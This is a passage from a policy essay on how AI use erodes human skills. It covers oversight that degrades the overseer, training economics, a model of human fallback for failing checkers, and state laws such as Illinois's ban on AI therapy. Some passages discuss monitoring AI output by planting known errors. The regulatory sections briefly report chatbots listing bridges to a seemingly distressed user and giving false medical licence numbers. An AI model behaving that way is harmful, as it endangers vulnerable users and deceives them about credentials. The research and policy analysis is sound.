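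Fan distinguishes a tool's design from how much of the thinking its user does. Someone can read hints passively, or question a complete answer until they understand it. Other trials in Fan's review suggest that the user's share of the thinking matters a great deal. Contractor and Reyes gave some of their 211 participants an AI assistant and found that this group later scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the others when working without it, enough to move an average person to about the 61st percentile. Most of the gain lasted at least a week. It came mainly from people who had asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their advantage when they no longer had it. In trials with 1,222 people, Liu and colleagues found that people performed worse unaided after using AI, especially if they had asked for solutions instead of hints.

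In all these comparisons people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more motivated or more able. Assigning the tool at random doesn't solve this, because researchers cannot control how much thinking people do when they use it.

Making learners do more of the work also has limits. In a semester-long trial with 329 students, Alsaiari and colleagues compared AI feedback that told students what to change with feedback that only prompted them to reflect. Students who got only the prompts were much less likely to revise their work, and a mixture of the two worked best. Students can revise without learning, but a beginner who does not know what to do with a hint will not learn much from it.

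AI also appears more helpful when people can use it during the test. Rismanchian and colleagues examined 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform and found that students spent less time on problems AI could answer after ChatGPT's release. Their results got worse on supervised tests and better on unsupervised ones. FutureEd's *From the Field* quotes Rismanchian's worry that the same "cognitive surrender" may be happening in writing and science. In Lenharo's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026), information scientist Kevin Crowston describes people who perform well with AI as "borrowing skills" that they are not developing themselves.

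### Does supervising AI make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues make the broader and more pessimistic claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They extend Bainbridge's point about lost practice to critical thinking. When an agent looks for the evidence, compares the options and works out the problem, its supervisor gets worse at judging its work, and a beginner may never learn to judge it well.

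They also describe a feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems partly on whether users approve of the output. A tired supervisor tends to approve whatever reads smoothly, so training can favour confident, simplified summaries, which make it harder for the next supervisor to notice a problem.

The programmers' poor debugging scores support the part of the argument about beginners. But the support agents are evidence against the general claim, because they spent months judging an AI's suggestions and seem to have got better at their jobs. Half the AI-assisted programmers were not harmed either. This evidence suggests that supervising an AI harms people's skill when they stop thinking about the work, which does not always happen.

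Mitchell and colleagues could fairly object that the support agents still handled every conversation themselves, whereas an AI agent does the whole job and asks a person to approve it. None of the three studies covers that situation. Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents to harm learning more than a chat assistant does, because agents need even less from the user, but they did not test one. A 2018 study of accountants comes closer. Software had automated their work for more than a decade, and when the company took it away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, Lenharo reports. However, the software was not AI, and the accountants had known the work to begin with.

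In the support study, the best agents may also have grown over-reliant on the AI. They followed its suggestions more often over time, even though the quality of their conversations fell slightly after they got access to it.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that supervisors regularly do the work without AI (a practice floor) and sometimes record their own judgement before seeing the AI's. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether supervisors catch them. An employer could use this test to supply the missing evidence, by comparing how many of the same errors are caught by people who learned the job with AI and people who learned it without.

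### Why a firm might stop training juniors

The economist Gary Becker identified a reason for firms not to train beginners. If a firm pays to teach a general skill, a rival can hire the worker away once they have learned it. The economist Luis Garicano explains in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* that employers get round this by having juniors earn money for the firm while they learn. A law firm can bill a first-year lawyer's contract review at $400–600 an hour, which pays for the training before the lawyer can leave. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm loses that income.

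Garicano and Luis Rayo model this mathematically in *Training in the Age of AI*. In their model, juniors cannot afford training and cannot credibly promise to pay for it later, so they pay by working for less than the value of what they produce. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) explains that AI affects this bargain in two ways. AI does the simple work, so juniors have to know more before they are useful. It also makes fully trained people more productive, so there is more to gain from training juniors.

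The outcome depends on the ratio of a fully trained person's output with AI to the output of a junior who knows just enough to outperform AI working alone. If that ratio is above *e* (about 2.718), training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable for the firm as it was before AI. Below *e*, the firm has less knowledge left to sell, training gets shorter, and further progress in AI could end it.

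A simplified version of the model shows where *e* comes from. Suppose a junior works unpaid during training but can leave at any time and earn whatever they are able to produce. Let *y* be a trained worker's yearly output, *r* the interest rate and *T* the length of training in years. To stop the junior from leaving early, the firm has to teach gradually, so that after *t* years the junior can produce no more than

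*y* × *e*^(−*r*(*T* − *t*))

The firm's total profit, valued at the start, is then *yTe*^(−*rT*), which is highest when *T* = 1/*r*. On that schedule, the junior starts out producing *y*/*e*. If AI alone produces less than that, the junior is useful from the first day and the firm can carry on as before. If AI produces more, the firm must first teach the junior enough to outproduce it, and gets no work in return for that part of the training.

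In this version, if a trained worker produces only twice as much as AI alone, training is 31% shorter but the firm's profit falls by only 6%. If the trained worker produces 1.2 times as much, profit falls by 59% and may no longer cover the cost of hiring. Firms might therefore go on training juniors for years as AI improves and then stop suddenly.

Ide's model also predicts that firms will automate more junior work than is good for society, because they keep the savings while much of the harm falls on later generations, who have fewer skilled people to learn from. In a rough calculation, automating 30% of entry-level tasks lowers long-run growth in American output per person by 0.35 percentage points a year, from a starting rate of 2%, and automating 5% lowers it by 0.05 points. Ide does not offer this as a forecast. The calculation assumes that about two-thirds of growth comes from passing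 on tacit knowledge and that every automated task would have taught somebody something, and it leaves out any new ideas that AI itself helps to produce.

### Banning the tool or changing it

For people who already have a job or a place in a class, changing the tool looks better than banning it, though only slightly better in the school trial. Under a ban, every student would have done as well on the exam as the group without AI, which is about how well the students who used GPT Tutor did. The stronger reason to avoid a ban is that some people do learn from AI. Under a ban, Contractor and Reyes's participants would have missed out on their gains, and new support agents would have taken far longer to become good at the job.

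A ban is also hard to enforce. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of participants told not to use AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about 25% still did. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to check compliance. A student with homework every night has more reason to cheat than someone paid to take part in a one-hour study.

A redesigned tool is also easy to evade, because a student tired of hints can open an ordinary chatbot. Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that users like systems less when the design discourages over-reliance. Supervised tests without AI are easier to enforce than either, and they give students a reason to learn no matter which tool they practise with.

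A complement rule would not have protected the Turkish students. It would have allowed the harmful GPT Base as well as the harmless GPT Tutor, because both assisted students without replacing them. A strict rule would have banned both tools and the support agents' AI, since people can do school mathematics and answer customers' questions.

The strict rule has one advantage over better design because it would preserve the junior work that pays for training. Even a good tutor doesn't help someone whom no firm will hire. Kellogg Insight describes other ways to pay for training, such as trainees agreeing to work for lower wages for longer after they qualify, or governments offering grants and loans. Rayo would prefer universities to teach students enough to be worth more than AI on their first day of work, but that gets harder each time AI improves.

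## A model of how much human practice to keep when an automated checker can fail

Gan and Gan start from how well people need to perform when the machine fails, which the practice rules for pilots and reactor operators don't do. They model an organisation where staff and an automated checker both review changes to a software service, and the checker sometimes goes down. They prove some general results, but their detection rates and costs come from a simulation whose parameters they chose for illustration. Those figures show how skill, practice and outages could affect one another, but they aren't estimates for a real company.

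### Putting people and machines on one scale

A reviewer can pass a faulty change or flag a sound one. The hit rate is the share of faulty changes that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound changes flagged by mistake. The hit rate means little alone, since someone who flags everything scores 100%. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out signals from noise, combines the two rates in a sensitivity index called "d-prime":

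d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is −1.645. A reviewer who catches half the faulty changes and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones has a d′ of 1.645. A reviewer who flags changes at random has a d′ of 0.

Each change gives the reviewer a noisy impression of how suspicious it is. Faulty changes look more suspicious on average, and d′ is the gap between the two averages, measured in standard deviations of the noise. Independent impressions reduce the noise. Averaging four equally good ones halves it, which doubles d′ and quadruples d′². The square therefore grows in step with the amount of evidence, and contributions from different sources add up:

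d′² = 0.25 + human skill + checker

The 0.25 represents what people can detect without training for the task. In one version of the simulation, staff skill adds 2.46 and the checker adds 6.25. With the 0.25, the total is 8.96, so d′ is 2.99, and at a 5% false-alarm rate the organisation catches 91.1% of faulty changes. Without the checker, the total drops to 2.71 and the organisation catches 50.0%.

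The addition works only if people and the checker make independent mistakes. If both rely on the same incorrect reference document, they will miss the same faults, and the sum will overstate how much they catch together.

### Why a better checker leaves people less skilled

Extra evidence helps less when there is already plenty of it. If staff have a skill of 2.46, one more unit of skill would raise detection by about 11 percentage points with no checker, 7 with the weakest of the simulation's three checkers, 2 with the middle one, and only 0.1 with the strongest. Practice costs the same in every case, so an organisation with a good checker has less reason to pay for practice.

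In the simulation, staff lose 15% of their skill each period. The organisation can rebuild it by having people do some routine work by hand or by paying for separate training. The checker is down 20% of the time, in outages that average about eight periods. The organisation knows that skill fades, bears all the harm from missed errors, and chooses whatever minimises its total cost. The table shows the results after the checker has worked without interruption for a long time.

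| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Staff skill | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | 5 periods later | 10 periods later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weakest | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

With the strongest checker, the organisation gives up routine practice and keeps only a little training, because the first units of training are cheaper than practice. When the checker fails, the staff catch 21.5% of errors, not much more than the 12.6% that untrained people would catch. This result illustrates Bainbridge's argument numerically, and it doesn't depend on anyone having made a mistake.

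The strongest checker is still the best one to have. Over a long run that includes outages, the organisation using it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one using the weakest. During outages alone, however, it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0% for the other. The 21.5% is a worst case because it follows a long spell without an outage. In the average outage, staff with the strongest checker begin by catching about 28% of errors.

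The result depends on the assumption that human skill is useful while the checker works. Otherwise, a better checker could not make that skill redundant. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm that needs a worker's skill only when the AI fails. In that model, improving the AI's output does not by itself make the skill less valuable to the firm, though making the AI fail less often can.

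Gan and Gan's model also contains an exception. If the organisation allows a false alarm rate below about 2.3% and catches fewer than half of errors, more evidence from the checker can make human skill more useful. A weak checker under a strict limit on false alarms might therefore encourage practice.

### Training that comes too late

The organisation could wait for the checker to fail and then retrain its staff. Suppose it needs a skill level of 1 throughout an outage, loses 10% of its skill each period, and finds that new training starts to help only after four periods. It has to make four rounds of decisions with the skill it already has. If it starts at exactly 1, it falls to 0.90, then 0.81, then 0.729. To have 1 left in the fourth round, it must start with

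1 / 0.9³ ≈ 1.372

The reserve grows quickly as training takes longer. With a lag of eight periods, the organisation would need 1/0.9⁷, or about 2.09.

Suppose staff are required to catch half of all errors, with the same 5% false-alarm rate. If they catch just half when the outage starts, they will catch only about 41% by the fourth round. To still catch half in that round, they have to catch about 60% at the start.

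An organisation can hold a smaller reserve if trainees are already due to qualify during the outage, or if checking by hand restores some skill. It must be sure of this in advance, because training that takes effect in the fifth period can't correct a decision made in the second. In the simulation behind the table, training helps after one period. If it took longer, the organisation with the strongest checker would recover more slowly than the table shows.

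### Minimising losses or guaranteeing a minimum

The organisation in the simulation minimises its expected loss, which is the cost of practice and training plus the average harm from missed errors. The less likely an outage is, the less the organisation spends preparing for one. A detection floor instead requires staff to be able to catch a given share of errors whenever the checker fails, however rarely that happens.

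Gan and Gan calculate how much a 50% floor adds to the costs of organisations that all start with a skill of 2.5. Without a floor, the total cost per period is 1.835 with the weakest checker, 1.203 with the middle one and 0.701 with the strongest. The floor adds nothing in the first two cases, because those organisations would keep enough skill anyway. With the strongest checker it adds 0.106, or about 15%, which brings the total to 0.807. That is still a third less than the total with the middle checker, although these figures leave out the price of the checker itself.

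In the model, the cheapest way to maintain that skill is the middle organisation's mix of keeping 31% of routine work for people and adding some training. A stricter floor costs more. To catch 90% of errors unaided at the same false-alarm rate, staff would need a skill of 8.31, about 3.4 times the middle organisation's level.

A floor is practical because nobody has to estimate how often outages happen or how long they last, and most organisations have seen too few outages to know. Average downtime isn't enough either, because a checker that is down 20% of the time could have many short outages or a few long ones. If outages are long, the first unit of skill is worth 4.38 to the organisation during an outage but only 1.98 while the checker works, so the organisation has the strongest reason to invest after an outage has started.

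The expected-loss calculation also assumes that errors are equally common whether or not the checker works. But one software change might both disable the checker and introduce new faults, and an organisation that ignored this would keep too little skill. A floor does not depend on this assumption, because it sets the share of errors to catch regardless of how many there are.

Making organisations pay for the harm they cause would help but would not replace a floor. If the organisation with the middle checker bears only 30% of the harm rather than all of it, it keeps a skill of 0.57 instead of 2.46, and its staff catch 23% of errors instead of 50% when the checker fails. The organisation with the strongest checker falls far short of a 50% floor even when it bears all the harm.

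A regulator could test whether an organisation meets the floor by turning the checker off and planting known errors. Gan and Gan recommend scoring false alarms too, so nobody can pass by rejecting everything. With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, the test could distinguish staff who catch half of errors from staff who catch 90%. It could not reliably detect the skill lost in one period, so the regulator would need larger or repeated tests to notice a gradual decline.

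The European Union's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to competent, trained people, but does not specify how those people should stay competent once AI does the routine work. Many of the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026 but have been delayed until 2 December 2027, according to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026).

### Ways to need less human skill

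The organisation can keep a small human reserve, or none, if another way to handle a checker failure is available in time. It could run a second checker, as long as the two don't fail together. It could also postpone the changes until the checker is back, suspend the service or bring in outside experts.

Reviewers can also become more suspicious during an outage. If they accept a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5%, staff at the organisation with the strongest checker catch 50.6% of errors when the checker first fails, up from 21.5%. That would meet the 50% floor with no extra practice. A 90% floor would require a skill of 4.26 instead of 8.31. But reviewers would hold up one sound change in five, which an organisation might tolerate for a few days but not for months.

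These measures protect the service without preserving anyone's skill, so a regulator who cares only about safety should accept them. Someone who values human skill for other reasons would need a separate argument for practice.

### How the answer depends on the way people learn

In this model, people learn from any work they do by hand. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, assumes that they learn only when the AI fails. The share of work that must involve people to keep their skill constant is then

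h = γ / (φπ + γ)

where π is how often the AI fails, φ is how fast people learn from failures and γ is how fast they forget. As failures become rarer, h rises towards 1. Bauer's illustrative figures are 75% for software development, where the AI fails in 30% of cases, and 92% for radiology, where it fails in 10%.

Those shares are far above the 31% that meets a 50% floor in Gan and Gan's simulation, although the two models measure different things. Bauer's assumption seems reasonable for someone who only watches an AI work and has little to do until it fails. It is much less plausible for a reviewer who examines a whole change unaided, because that examination is practice whether or not the AI would have got the change right. A practice floor should therefore count the work people do themselves and exclude hours spent supervising.

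The timing of practice may matter as well. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) models people who lose skill when they rely on AI, which leads them to rely on it more. In the model, people can end up with either lasting skill or lasting dependence, depending on where they start. If real people behave this way, practice before they come to rely on AI could help more than the same amount of practice later.

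Skilled reviewers must also make an effort, and Gan and Gan's model assumes they do. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that as AI becomes more reliable, it may become harder and more expensive for organisations to motivate people to check it, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. A practice floor would not solve that problem, because staff could do well in a monthly test with the checker off and still pay little attention when it is on.

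### Two proposals for keeping people in practice

In *When Not to Automate*, Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026) of Santander AI Lab propose that a firm assess each job before deciding whether to automate it. The firm first checks whether automation would save at least 15%. If so, it scores the job from 0 to 1 on four risks: losing knowledge that nobody has written down, becoming less resilient to failures, breaking current or future regulations, and losing the trust of customers or staff. A score of 0.70 or more on any of these rules out full automation, as does a weighted average of 0.60 or more, which catches jobs with several moderate risks.

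They apply the method to simplified profiles of four jobs, each of which would halve its costs if automated:

| Job | Deciding score | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entering invoices | Average risk, 0.10 | Automate |
| Handling incidents when software breaks | Resilience, 0.82 | Keep the human role |
| Coaching managers | Trust, 0.83 | AI assists and a person decides |
| Reviewing major design decisions | Unwritten knowledge, 0.80 | Keep the human role |

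Two of these outcomes are reserved tasks and one is a complement rule. If a job fails on regulation or on the average, the AI does the work and a person supervises. Gan and Gan would expect skill to fade under this arrangement, yet the protocol sets no minimum amount of practice for the supervisor.

The protocol also issues a warning when AI does at least 80% of the work in a process, measured by time, unless regulations require a person to be involved at some step. In one example, AI does four of the five steps in approving a loan and supervised AI does the fifth, so there is no warning. But a legal requirement for a supervisor doesn't show that the supervisor could take over.

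One part of the resilience score seems backwards. It rates a job as safer to automate if the person doing it detects new kinds of threat than if they don't. This factor alone changes the score by about 0.17, enough to decide some cases. A firm that wanted to keep the people who catch what machines miss would reverse this scoring.

The lab's own experts set the weights and thresholds by consensus. A comparison with past automation decisions is under way but has no results yet. For now, the method is more useful as a list of questions than as a way to calculate the right answer.

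Google DeepMind's proposal is closer to a practice floor. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) discuss systems that divide a project among AI agents and people. They suggest that such a system should "perhaps occasionally" give people tasks it would otherwise give to AI, so that they maintain their skills. It could also ask experts to explain their judgements in detail, to keep them thinking about the work.

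For junior staff, they propose a system that tracks each person's progress and assigns tasks just beyond their current ability. The AI would provide templates and share the work at first, then help less as the person improved. This deals with never-skilling, which Gan and Gan's model leaves out because staff in that model only maintain or rebuild a skill. A system that assigns all the work could also record how much practice everyone gets, which the FAA never managed to find out for pilots.

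Tomašev and colleagues do not say how many tasks to hand back, and they report no test of the idea. A firm could use the detection floor to set the number, raising or lowering the share of tasks handed back until its staff passed an unaided test. Some employers already use simpler rules. Singh and colleagues mention minimum numbers of cases that people must handle without AI before getting access to it, and report that Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem before using AI.

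Google's advice to its business customers leaves out keeping people in practice. *How agents can delegate better* (Tomasev and Yadav, August 2026) draws four principles from the DeepMind paper, on checking work, controlling costs, protecting data and questioning unclear instructions. It also advises that human time "should only be invoked when necessary". A company following that advice would have no reason to give a task back to people if AI could do it.

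### A practice floor compared with a ban

A strict rule would ban the checker, because people can review software changes. In Gan and Gan's simulation, doing all the routine work by hand adds 0.5 units of skill per period. Staff also lose 15% of their skill each period, so with practice alone their skill would level off at about 3.3, enough to catch 60% of errors. With the most cost-effective amount of extra training, they would catch about 80%. The organisation with the strongest checker has no practice floor and catches 91% on average, including during outages.

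A ban would also increase the total loss from harm, practice and training. On the same assumptions, this loss would be more than 2 units per period for an organisation with no checker, compared with 0.807 for one that had the strongest checker and met a 50% floor.

The ban does better when an outage begins, because staff under the ban would catch 80% of errors instead of 50%. That could matter if errors during outages were unusually harmful. But an organisation could set its floor at 80%, give its staff the same practice and training as under the ban, and still use the checker the rest of the time. In the model, it would then match the ban during outages and do better on all other days.

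That argument assumes people learn as much from working by hand when a checker will look at the result afterwards. If they take less care because they expect it to catch their mistakes, the same hours of practice will produce less skill. The Polish colonoscopy study gives some reason to worry about this, though the later studies mostly do not. To justify a ban on these grounds, its supporters would need to show that people learn much less from practice while the checker is still in use, and that longer practice or a separate test could not make up the difference.

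## Illinois's ban on AI therapy

Illinois has reserved psychotherapy for human practitioners since 1 August 2025, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which both chambers had passed unanimously. Inspectors could examine a locomotive or a power loom in person, but AI therapy is a private conversation on someone's phone, so the Act is a harder test of whether a government can enforce a rule that reserves a task for people.

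### What the Act forbids and allows

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* has one rule for anyone who offers therapy and another for therapists. Under the first, nobody may provide, advertise or otherwise offer therapy to the public in Illinois, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The act defines therapy as any service provided to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental or behavioural health.

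The licensed professionals include psychologists, social workers, counsellors and family therapists. They may use AI for some parts of their work:

| A therapist may not let AI | A therapist may use AI to |
| --- | --- |
| Make therapeutic decisions on its own | Schedule appointments and process bills |
| Communicate with clients therapeutically | Draft messages about practical arrangements |
| Produce treatment plans that the therapist has not reviewed and approved | Keep records, including therapy notes |
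| Detect emotions or mental states | Analyse anonymised data on progress, subject to the therapist's review |

The therapist stays responsible for everything the AI produces. Before using AI in this way on a recorded or transcribed session, the therapist must tell the client in writing what the AI is for and get explicit consent. Accepting a website's general terms of use does not count as consent. The law's definition of a licensed professional leaves out physicians, so these limits appear not to apply to psychiatrists.

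Illinois House Democrats (2025) said in a press release that therapists could not use AI to make treatment plans, but the statute allows AI to draft a plan if the therapist reviews and approves it. This part of the Act is a complement rule. A regulator can see from the file that the therapist approved the plan, but not how carefully the therapist read the draft.

The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation (IDFPR) enforces the Act. It can investigate any suspected violation and, after a hearing, impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, with the amount depending partly on the harm done. Clients do not break the law by confiding in a chatbot. The Act also exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy.

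### Why Illinois passed it

IDFPR's announcement, *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), gave three reasons for the law: to protect patients from unqualified AI, to protect therapists' jobs and to protect children. It mentioned a chatbot that had recommended "a small hit of meth" to a fictional former addict. Representative Barbara Hernandez compared AI therapy to a diagnosis from someone pretending to have medical training.

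None of these statements mentions preserving therapists' skills. The case for the law was that AI did therapy badly, whereas Bainbridge worried about machines good enough for people to stop doing the work themselves. Mario Treto Jr., who heads the department, told Newsday that therapy requires empathy, clinical judgement and ethical responsibility, "none of which AI can truly replicate right now". As AI improves, that reason weakens, but the argument for preserving skills gets stronger because people have less reason to stay in practice.

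The Act probably preserves some skill anyway. Therapists still have to listen to their clients and work out what is wrong without software that reads emotions. They may lose some practice if AI writes their notes, since writing up a session means deciding what mattered in it. But the Act doesn't require anyone to test therapists, so it won't produce evidence of whether they keep their skills. It also gives them no role in checking the chatbots that people use on their own, so any skill it preserves won't improve oversight of those chatbots.

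### The same conversation from another product

In *Q&A with Sara Gerke*, an interview by the University of Illinois institute IGPA, Gerke, a law professor, says the Act stops companies from marketing AI as a therapist but leaves people free to use ChatGPT for similar conversations. The Act does not mention general chatbots. Its definition of therapy might cover a chatbot intended to improve a user's mental health, but OpenAI does not sell ChatGPT for that purpose, and the exemption for self-help materials suggests that how a company presents its product matters.

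The Act reserves a task for therapists, but for software companies it works mostly as a marketing rule. Earkick, whose chatbot looks like a cartoon panda, kept its service open in Illinois despite the uncertainty. Newsday reported that in September 2025 the company also stopped describing the panda as "Your empathetic AI counselor" and began calling it a "chatbot for self care". The company had at first avoided calling the chatbot a therapist, then adopted the term after users did, so that people searching for therapy would find the app.

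Ash, which its makers advertised as the "first AI designed for therapy", blocked people in Illinois from setting up a profile. Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025) quotes a message telling them the state was "currently figuring out how to set policies around services like Ash". Another message, according to Newsday, said Illinois had banned apps like Ash while leaving alone the unregulated chatbots it had meant to control. Meditation apps such as Calm remain legal.

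Ash's makers have an obvious interest in this complaint, but it has some merit. Jared Moore, a Stanford researcher, tested how chatbots respond to people who seem to be in trouble. When told that the user had just lost their job and wanted to know which New York bridges were taller than 25 metres, several chatbots listed bridges, according to the Daily Herald's *Illinois bans AI therapy as some states begin to scrutinize chatbots*. A ban on products sold as therapy does not stop a general chatbot from giving that answer.

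The Act may also keep out better products. In March 2025 a team at Dartmouth College published the first known randomised trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment. People with anxiety, depression or eating disorders who used the chatbot, Therabot, had meaningfully milder symptoms after eight weeks than people who did not. The trial did not compare Therabot with a human therapist, and staff monitored every exchange and intervened when a reply was harmful or did not follow good practice. The trial is therefore evidence that a closely supervised chatbot can be better than no chatbot, which is the relevant comparison for someone who can't find or afford a therapist.

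A licensed therapist apparently could not offer Therabot in Illinois even if they read every message, because the Act bars therapists from letting AI communicate therapeutically with clients. Nicholas Jacobson, whose lab leads the Therabot research, told Newsday that Illinois gave developers no clear way to show that an app was safe and effective. Vermont's 2026 law is less strict and exempts studies that an institutional review board or privacy board has approved, according to Digital Health Insights.

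Kyle Hillman, who lobbied for the Illinois law through the National Association of Social Workers, rejects the idea that chatbots can make up for a shortage of therapists. He called it "such a privileged position" to offer a bot to someone with suicidal thoughts because no therapist is available. This is a good objection to leaving such a person alone with a chatbot, but a weaker one to a supervised service for people with milder problems, whom the Act treats the same way.

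Nobody seems to have good figures on how many people use general chatbots for therapy. *New Illinois Law Restricts AI Use in Therapy Sessions*, by the law firm Taft, cites an April 2025 Harvard Business Review study that ranked "therapy and companionship" as the top use of generative AI. The ranking does not give the number of users, and it combines people seeking treatment with people who want company. Earkick's chief executive speaks of "millions", but she sells one of the products. To find out whether the Act changed anything, researchers could survey people in Illinois and a neighbouring state without a ban, ideally with figures from before August 2025.

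Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association expects people to go on using chatbots for emotional support whatever states do. A state could require general chatbots to refuse such conversations, but companies would then need software to recognise when a user was distressed, a judgement the Illinois Act forbids therapists to leave to AI. A refusal could also turn away people who have nobody else to talk to. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reported that companies were pressing states to word chatbot rules to exempt some of their key products.

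### Complaints and lawsuits

Treto told the Daily Herald that enforcement would depend on complaints. People who like their chatbot have no reason to complain, and therapists may never learn that they lost a client to one. The department does not appear to have announced any fines under the Act by late 2026. That could mean companies are complying, as Ash did, or that few people complain.

Companies also don't know how much a disclaimer would protect them. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, asked whether a company could comply just by posting one on its website. Treto would not discuss examples and said he would follow "the letter of the law". The institute also suggested that the ban could be challenged under the First Amendment. A state can license professional conduct, but a company might argue that a chatbot's words are protected speech.

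Pennsylvania has used an ordinary medical licensing law to act more directly against a seller. In May 2026 the state sued the company behind Character.AI, a site where users talk to customisable characters, for the unlawful practice of medicine. In its *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), the Pennsylvania Department of State asks a court to order the company to stop. The licensing law does not require the state to prove that any particular person was harmed. A key part of the state's case is that a character gave a false Pennsylvania medical licence number. According to the law firm Dechert, the company's defence is that it tells users the characters are fictional, so users cannot reasonably claim to have relied on them.

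A month later the news organisation Spotlight PA tried similar conversations elsewhere. White (2026) reported in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* that chatbots on five other sites also gave false licence numbers when prompted. On some of these sites the reporter had to describe a doctor before the chatbot would play one. Even a ban on using a professional title is hard to apply when the user creates the character, because the company may never have advertised a doctor.

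### Other states

Five more states restricted AI therapy in 2026. By November, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) listed Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont alongside Illinois and Nevada. *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) reported that Tennessee prohibits AI systems that present themselves as qualified mental health professionals, while Vermont prohibits AI from delivering mental health services independently. Rhode Island's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Quartz (2026) reported that Nevada can fine violators up to $15,000, while Utah lets chatbots offer mental health support if they disclose that they are software and protect users' information.

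California nearly joined them. Its bill, SB 903, would have let AI score a mental health questionnaire but required a licensed professional to interpret the result. People turn to chatbots partly because the mental health system is overburdened, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026). The legislature passed the bill with only one vote against it across both houses' final votes, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026. He thought its restrictions were too broad and objected to requiring a professional to directly approve routine screening results, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026).

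Newsom signed a different bill, AB 1979, which bars AI from independently performing work reserved for licensed clinicians and requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement. But he vetoed a bill that would have protected clinicians from retaliation when they overrule an AI, because it would have made the state's Labor Commissioner decide questions about clinical standards. Without that protection, a nurse who has the skill to see that the software is wrong may still go along with it if her employer bought the system and wants everyone to use it.

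### Titles, tasks, staffing and dismissals

Rules outside therapy apply to different parts of a job. Most of the rules below are reported in Bloomberg Government's *Statehouse AI Job-Loss Solutions Range From Punitive to Positive* (2025) and PYMNTS's *States Move to Regulate Workplace Tech as Automation, Monitoring Spread Across Sectors* (2025).

| Rule | What it controls | Latest known status |
| --- | --- | --- |
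| Oregon and California bans on advertising a chatbot as a licensed nurse | A title | Enacted by 2025 |
| Illinois bill listing nursing work that AI may not do | Named tasks | Introduced; still described as a bill in August 2026 |
| Illinois ban on replacing community-college teachers with AI | A job | Enacted by 2025 |
| California and Colorado bills requiring human drivers in commercial delivery vehicles | A staffing level | Vetoed by October 2025 |
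| Hangzhou ruling on AI and layoffs | A dismissal | Decided on appeal |
| California's No Robo Bosses Act | How an employer decides to discipline or dismiss someone | Vetoed in 2025; a new version signed on 30 September 2026 |

A ban on using a title is the easiest of these to check, since an inspector only has to read the advertisement. It also does the least to preserve skill, because a hospital could rename the software and use it for the same work. The driver bills would have been easy to enforce too, but a person in the cab of a self-driving van might not drive it. The railway firemen's agreement had the same weakness. At a college, an inspector can find out which teacher is responsible for a course but not whether that teacher or an AI prepared the lessons.

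The nursing bill is more promising for preserving nurses' skills. Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, explains that it would reserve for nurses assessments, care plans, triage and decisions to admit, discharge or transfer patients, so they would keep practising the judgements that matter most. Khan, who follows state laws on technology and work, is one of the few people in this debate to raise deskilling directly. She warns that algorithms can replace workers' judgement even when nobody loses a job, and that lower pay can follow.

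The Hangzhou case concerned only the worker's dismissal. According to TechTarget's *Bans on AI layoffs*, Chinese law permits layoffs only when circumstances beyond the employer's control make them necessary, and an appeal court in Hangzhou held that adopting AI is not such a circumstance. The decision does not bind courts elsewhere in China. It also does not stop a company from hiring nobody when the employee retires, or from giving the work to AI and moving the employee to another post, where they could keep a salary but lose the skill.

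Rules about dismissal also depend on employers giving their real reasons. New York requires companies to disclose when AI or automation causes a mass layoff. Bloomberg Government reported that no company had done so by October 2025, although the recruiting firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas had counted about 17,000 job losses that year that employers attributed to AI or automation. The two are not directly comparable, because Challenger counts layoff announcements generally and New York's disclosures cover one state. Still, employers seem more willing to attribute layoffs to AI when speaking to investors than when reporting to the government.

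California's No Robo Bosses Act requires more than a human signature on an automated decision. It prohibits employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Khan, writing before Newsom signed the bill, reported that it also required the human reviewer to compile independent evidence about the worker. Gathering evidence gives managers some practice at judging employees and gives inspectors something to examine, though managers could still ask another AI to compile the evidence.

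### AI prescribing with staged review

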